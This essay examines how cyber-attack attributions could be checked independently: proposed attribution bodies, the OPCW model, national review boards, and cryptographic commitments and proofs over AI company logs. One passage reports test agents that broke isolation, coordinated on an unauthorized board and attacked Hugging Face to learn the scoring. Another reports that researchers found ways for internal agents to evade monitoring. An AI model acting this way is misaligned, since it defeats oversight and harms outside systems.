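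Outside experts may also have trouble taking part. Of the 92 organizations that applied to attend, 50 were turned away because at least one state objected, which it could do without giving a reason. Many of the 50 were network operators and researchers, who could tell diplomats what evidence an accuser can safely publish. The forum's two working groups, which are supposed to hold more technical discussions, are due to meet for the first time from December 7 to 11.

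## Who could verify such claims independently?

The UN's new forum gives diplomats a place to discuss rules, but it has no investigators. Since at least 2014, researchers and companies have proposed an independent body that would examine the evidence behind a cyber accusation and say who was responsible, but nobody has created one. Security firms, a few university groups and some nonprofits do part of this work. Several techniques could let outsiders check secret evidence without publishing it.

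### Four proposals

The most detailed plan comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. Its report *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) proposed a consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research institutes. Governments could volunteer evidence but couldn't join, partly because they would try to steer the consortium away from their own hacking.

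Suppose Norland wanted the consortium to investigate the attack on its tax office. Only a victim could ask for help, and the consortium could refuse. If it accepted, a team of usually fewer than ten people would examine the tax office's systems under a confidentiality agreement. Members would analyze the evidence separately before comparing conclusions, and colleagues outside the team would look for flaws in the result. Sudland could respond before publication. The consortium would then publish its finding, its confidence level and any dissents, but wouldn't recommend a punishment.

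The consortium would also rate how sophisticated each attack was, because victims have a reason to exaggerate. These ratings would help outsiders judge whether AI made a difference. But victims don't have the AI company's logs, so unless the company volunteered them, the consortium might be unable to confirm that the attackers used AI. It is also unclear who could request an investigation of propaganda. Even when hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid, Davis and colleagues found it hard to say whether the victim was the control center, the government or the customers who lost power.

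Microsoft, which paid for RAND's study, had its own plan, which changed over time. The 2016 version included government experts. Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*, a policy paper that press reports date to April 2017, describes a non-governmental organization led by the private sector, whose findings governments could not veto. But in Microsoft's *Growing consensus on the need for an international treaty*, published the same month, the company's president, Brad Smith, still called for a "public-private group" that would also draw on governments.

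Under the policy paper's plan, companies would agree to share data, and outside experts would review each finding before publication. The organization would take only the most serious cases, such as attacks on power grids, financial systems or the core of the internet. The LAMEHUG emails to Ukrainian officials probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would most propaganda.

In the 2018 white paper *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues at Georgia Tech's Internet Governance Project asked whether attribution needs a central institution or whether a looser network might be enough. A year later, representatives of Georgia Tech, Citizen Lab and ETH Zürich described such a network of university groups and independent researchers, the Transnational Attribution Working Group, at an event summarized in ICT4Peace's *Meeting report workshop on trusted attribution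 in cyberspace*.

Internet Governance Project's *Just the facts* (2019) argues that such researchers should state and test rival hypotheses from the start, as well as review each other's work. Peer review can discredit a bad attribution, but testing alternatives early would lead to better ones. The project brought together more than two dozen researchers and practitioners in May 2020 to discuss how to do this, according to its *Workshop synopsis* (2020). ICT4Peace's *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace* proposes a similar peer-review network that would also include companies and governments. A network is probably the cheapest option and could start immediately with published evidence, but nobody would be required to give it unpublished evidence.

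The fourth proposal, from two international lawyers, is the least specific. *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (Shany and Schmitt, 2020) leaves open whether the mechanism's members would be officials, private experts or both. It concentrates on who would use the mechanism: countries that can't investigate for themselves, governments that want others to join an accusation, and organizations such as the EU that impose cyber sanctions.

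The table compares these plans with the investigation team of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the only one of the five that is a standing body with official powers.

| Body | Members | Access to evidence | Output | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's consortium | 20 to 40 experts, no governments | The victim opens its systems, and others may volunteer evidence | Public findings, with dissents | Undecided: foundations or technology companies |
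| Microsoft's organization | Mainly technical experts, led by the private sector | Data-sharing agreements with companies | Peer-reviewed public findings | Not stated |
| University network | University groups and independent researchers | No guaranteed access | Peer-reviewed attributions | No settled source |
| International mechanism | Left open | Left open | Left open | Not stated |
| OPCW team | Staff of a treaty organization | Samples, witnesses and records, though a state may refuse entry | Public reports that name those responsible | Member states |

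### Why chemical samples are easier to check

Until 2018, the OPCW's experts could say where and when someone had used a chemical weapon in Syria, but not who had used it. That June, its members voted 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible, over Russia's objections. Its Investigation and Identification Team has since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks and the Islamic State group for another. The UN's cyber forum couldn't have approved such a change over Russia's objections, because it decides by consensus.

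In 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reported on a chlorine attack in the Syrian town of Douma, drawing on 70 environmental and medical samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images, and models of how the gas spread. The OPCW can send samples to more than 20 certified laboratories in different countries, as Grindal and colleagues point out. To stay certified, a laboratory has to pass regular tests on samples whose contents the organizers already know. Cyber investigators have no internationally recognized forensic process or shared test, so outsiders can't look up how often a particular firm gets attribution wrong.

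A computer file is easier to copy and share than a chemical sample, but also much easier to fake. Anyone who can edit a log can add a line that looks exactly like a real one. By contrast, making the nerve agent sarin takes equipment and skill, and the process leaves impurities that are hard to imitate. Investigators have compared sarin from attacks in Syria with samples from the stockpile that the Syrian government gave up in 2014.

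Inspectors can also collect chemical samples themselves, whereas an investigator who needs a server log usually gets it from the company or government whose claim is in question. After the 2018 poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, OPCW inspectors took their own samples and kept control of them until delivery to the laboratories.

Laboratory tests can't determine who gave an order, though. In Salisbury, the OPCW confirmed which poison Britain had found but didn't say who had used it. In Syria, its team needed witnesses and military information as well as chemical evidence. Bashar al-Assad's government refused to let the team into the country, and Russia rejected its findings. A body investigating cyber operations would probably face the same refusals, and it wouldn't have physical samples to rely on.

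### Why nobody has built a cyber version

Shany and Schmitt asked diplomats, lawyers and executives why the earlier proposals had stalled. Powerful states saw little use for a new body, because they already have investigators, spies and allies. Some also wanted the law to stay vague, since clearer rules might restrain only the countries that obey them. Lawfare's *Microsoft Proposes an Independent Body for Making Attribution Judgments* notes that Microsoft had anticipated this reluctance in its 2016 plan.

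Shany and Schmitt reply that the body would mainly serve weaker states. If Norland relies on a powerful ally to investigate, Sudland can dismiss the result as political. If Norland hires a security firm, Sudland can say the firm did it for the money. An independent finding would be harder to dismiss. This is a good argument for Norland, but Norland probably can't pay for the body or supply the intelligence that some cases require.

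Funding is a problem for every version. Grindal and colleagues ask why a country would finance an organization that might expose its own spying. Davis and colleagues suggest foundations or technology companies instead, but concede that relying on the richest firms would look bad. Microsoft, for example, could be paying for investigations of break-ins that exploited its own software.

Security firms also make money from what they know about hackers, so they have little reason to give it away. RAND's plan would protect trade secrets by letting each member work separately and keep its methods private, but Grindal and colleagues think the firms would still need to be paid.

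The consortium would also lack secret intelligence. Davis and colleagues admit that it couldn't solve some cases and would have to say so, but they argue that private investigators have often managed without help from governments. One of their examples, the Sony hack, is weaker support than it sounds. In 2016, a group of companies led by the security firm Novetta tied the attack to the hackers known as Lazarus, but didn't say that the North Korean government was behind them.

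*The Digital Geneva Convention* (2019) objects that Microsoft's plan overlooked existing international legal mechanisms. But an accused state has little reason to let the International Court of Justice hear a case against it.

The accused government might reject the new body's findings too. In 2021, a Chinese spokesperson said the technical details the United States had released about the Microsoft Exchange attacks were not "a complete chain of evidence". Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut (2023) explain in *Whodunit in Cyberspace* that states have no shared standard of evidence, so an accused government can always ask for more. Publishing the body's standard in advance wouldn't convince China, but it would help other countries decide whether China's objection was valid.

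One organization did come out of these discussions. In 2019, Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation backed the new CyberPeace Institute, which studies attacks and the harm they do. Shany and Schmitt say it produces information that can help others attribute attacks, and isn't really an attribution body itself. (Schmitt sat on its advisory board.)

Eichensehr argues in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that even a successful body shouldn't have a monopoly on attribution. In June 2016, CrowdStrike blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, almost four months before the US government did. A single institution might have waited until its most hesitant member agreed. Different audiences also trust different investigators, and competing firms have a reason to expose each other's mistakes.

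### A national review board

Governments have been more willing to create national boards. In 2022, the United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, in which officials and private experts studied major incidents. Like plane crash investigators, they mainly wanted to explain what had gone wrong so that it wouldn't happen again.

The board's best-known case began in 2023, when Chinese hackers got into American officials' email accounts through Microsoft's cloud. The board blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors", as quoted by Egan and Nie. It also pressed Microsoft about its public account of how the hackers had obtained a key that let them forge logins. Microsoft eventually corrected that account because it had found no evidence that the key was in the file the hackers supposedly took it from, which outsiders couldn't have discovered for themselves. Microsoft said it was working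 on all 16 of the board's recommendations to the company.

But the board had part-time members, few resources and no power to subpoena evidence, so it depended on companies' cooperation. The Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025, while the board was investigating break-ins at American phone companies by Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that Microsoft later listed among ARTEX's users. Australia has created a similar board, partly inspired by the American one.

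In February 2026, Egan and Nie proposed an AI Security Review Board to investigate the role of AI in real incidents, starting with cyberattacks. It would have its own funding and full-time members from government, industry and civil society, and it would publish its findings. It would also have subpoena power, so it could compel an American AI company to hand over its logs, which RAND's consortium can't do.

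If such a board investigated the breaches at American agencies, it could probably determine whether they happened and whether the attackers used AI agents. It might also find out how much the agents helped, for example by comparing the intrusions with the same group's earlier attempts. Requests to Claude or GPT would have left records that the board could demand. But attackers mostly connect ARTEX to DeepSeek models, so the logs may be in China, beyond the reach of an American subpoena, or may not exist.

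The board would have more trouble with the claim that China was responsible. The best evidence may belong to intelligence agencies, and a board that the president can dissolve is in a weak position to demand it. Even if the board saw all the evidence and agreed with the accusation, people in other countries would see one part of the American government supporting another.

A national board is most convincing when it embarrasses its own government, as the review of Australia's census did. If the American board found that an agency had failed to change an old password and that AI had made little difference, foreign readers would have good reason to believe it.

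### Who does the work now

Private investigators already make most public attributions. Grindal and colleagues looked at 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018 that the Council on Foreign Relations had listed as state-sponsored:

| Who publicly blamed someone | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Private actors only | 48 |
| Governments only | 15 |
| Both | 7 |
| Nobody | 12 |

"Private actors" includes news organizations as well as security firms, and "Both" may include cases in which private actors cited anonymous officials. But security firms can be closer to governments than the table suggests. Several have warned the US government before publishing. Mandiant's 2013 report on the Chinese army is the usual model for private attribution, but officials gave Mandiant some of the information in it, according to a book by the journalist Shane Harris that *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* cites.

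Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has no security products to sell and often takes cases that governments avoid. In 2016, the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor sent it suspicious text messages he had received on his iPhone. Citizen Lab found that the links led to spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and blamed the United Arab Emirates. Western governments had little reason to accuse a partner of spying on its own dissident. But Citizen Lab is small and depends on victims willing to share their devices.

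University groups do similar work on propaganda. Researchers at Clemson University exposed some of the early Storm-1516 stories, and Austin Wang's team found the leftover prompt aimed at Taiwan.

The United States has lost several organizations and tools that helped with this work:

- June 2024: The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online manipulation, was down to a few staff after lawsuits and congressional investigations. Stanford denied that it was closing the group.
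- August 2024: Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to see how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram.
- December 2024: The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed after Congress didn't renew it. A smaller successor closed in April 2025.
- February 2025: The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force.

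Republican politicians had accused some of these groups of helping to censor Americans, which the groups denied. The government offices were often the ones accusing adversaries, so closing them did little to reduce independent checking, though it left outsiders with fewer official findings to test. Losing CrowdTangle and most of the Stanford team hurt independent checking more directly. Before removing networks of fake accounts, Facebook and Twitter had given Stanford's researchers data on them that few other outsiders ever saw. Meta offers a replacement for CrowdTangle, but most newsrooms can't use it.

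### Letting a few outsiders see the evidence

Most of these investigators will never see a government's intercepts or an AI company's logs. An accuser that won't publish its evidence can still show it to a few people whom others trust.

A government could give outside experts security clearances, let them read the intelligence, and allow them to publish answers to a few agreed questions, such as how many separate sources support the claim that Sudland ordered the attack and whether any source contradicts it. Legislative committees already do something similar, but a panel could include experts from countries with no stake in the dispute.

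After an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan in 2010, experts from other countries, including Sweden, joined South Korea's investigation. It blamed a North Korean torpedo and published technical evidence. North Korea denied responsibility, but Davis and colleagues say most others found the conclusion credible. Governments haven't set up a standing international panel for cyber accusations. If one did, it should let the members search the files themselves, which the House Intelligence Committee's staff couldn't do.

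AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders read their internal records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face could not have learned all this from its own traffic records.

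Such access is becoming more regular. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's, the company reported in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can remove narrow passages. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organizations would work inside the company. All four can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

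An evaluator with this kind of access could settle much of the argument over GTG-1002, the hacking campaign that Anthropic blamed on China. They could read a sample of the sessions, work out what "80 to 90 percent" measured, and say whether the account records supported the attribution. But the companies set up these arrangements to examine their own AI systems. Using them to check an accusation against a foreign state would be new, and the companies would have to protect other customers' privacy.

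An evaluator would also need to check what activity is missing from the logs. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, METR reported that two outside researchers had found several ways for OpenAI's internal agents to avoid monitoring.

### Proving something about a file without publishing it

An accuser can also prove when it had a piece of evidence. It runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters, like the fingerprints investigators publish for malware. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically find a second file that produces the same string.

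If Norland published the fingerprint of an intercepted order today and released the order itself in ten years, anyone could confirm that Norland hadn't changed it in the meantime. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Norland should add a long random number to the file first, because otherwise Sudland could guess likely wordings of the order, calculate their fingerprints and see whether any matched.

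Norland could abuse commitments by publishing fingerprints for 50 contradictory documents and later revealing only the one that turned out to be right. To prevent this, it would have to say from the start how many commitments it had made and what each was supposed to show.

Timing can be the most important part of an AI company's evidence. With the Sputnik Africa post, for example, outsiders had to trust Anthropic that Claude's text came first. If Anthropic made a cryptographic commitment to its logs every hour, it could prove this for any post that appeared after the first commitment covering Claude's text.

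The company could prove that an entry was in its logs without revealing the rest. It would combine the fingerprints of its log entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and continue until only one was left to publish. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To show that one entry was among a billion, the company would need to reveal only that entry and about 30 fingerprints, one for each round of pairing, because each round halves the number of fingerprints and about 30 halvings reduce a billion to one.

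Companies already use this method to keep public records of the certificates that identify websites. In 2015, Google used such records to discover that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. AI companies could do the same with their logs, but Anthropic did not commit to doing so for the Sputnik post.

An AI company could use digital signatures to show that it vouches for a log. Its server would sign each entry with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. If each entry also contained the fingerprint of the one before it, nobody could remove an entry from the middle without leaving a visible break. Signed logs are common in other industries, and the company could publish signed excerpts with its threat reports.

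A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. A standard illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ana wants to convince Ben, who is color-blind, that they differ. Ben holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

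An AI company could commit cryptographically to its log, then prove that one account had sent more than 10,000 requests in an hour without revealing the account's name or any prompts. Some cryptocurrencies already use such proofs to show that payments are valid while hiding their details.

Researchers have also produced zero-knowledge proofs for language models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved that a model with 13 billion parameters had generated a particular output, in less than 15 minutes per proof. That is far too slow for every request to a large commercial model. Using such proofs to support a government's accusation is still only an idea.

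### Why a proof can't show that a log is genuine

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about a log is true, but not that the log records what actually happened. Suppose an employee at an AI company invents a conversation in which a user says he works for Sudland's army, and adds it to the log. The company can then produce a valid proof that the log contains this conversation.

Signatures and commitments also can't prove that a logged conversation is genuine. A signature shows that someone with the key approved the entry, but that person could have forged it. With a commitment, outsiders can check that the entry existed by a certain date. This is more useful if the company made the commitment before anyone had a reason to lie, though an employee who planned ahead could have invented the conversation before then. Even an accurate log may contain a user's lies about who he works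 for.

Evidence that a log is genuine has to come from outside it. An evaluator could inspect the system that writes the log and find out who can change it. Special hardware could sign each entry as the model produces it, which would make forgery harder for the company's own staff, though outsiders would then have to trust the hardware's maker.

The best check is often a record kept by someone else. Suppose the tax office in Norland recorded a strange request at 14:03:07, and the AI company's log shows its model writing the same request a second earlier. A forger would need access to both records or help from someone who had it. A forgery would be very hard to believe if each organization had committed to its log that evening, so that later changes could be detected, before the two had spoken.
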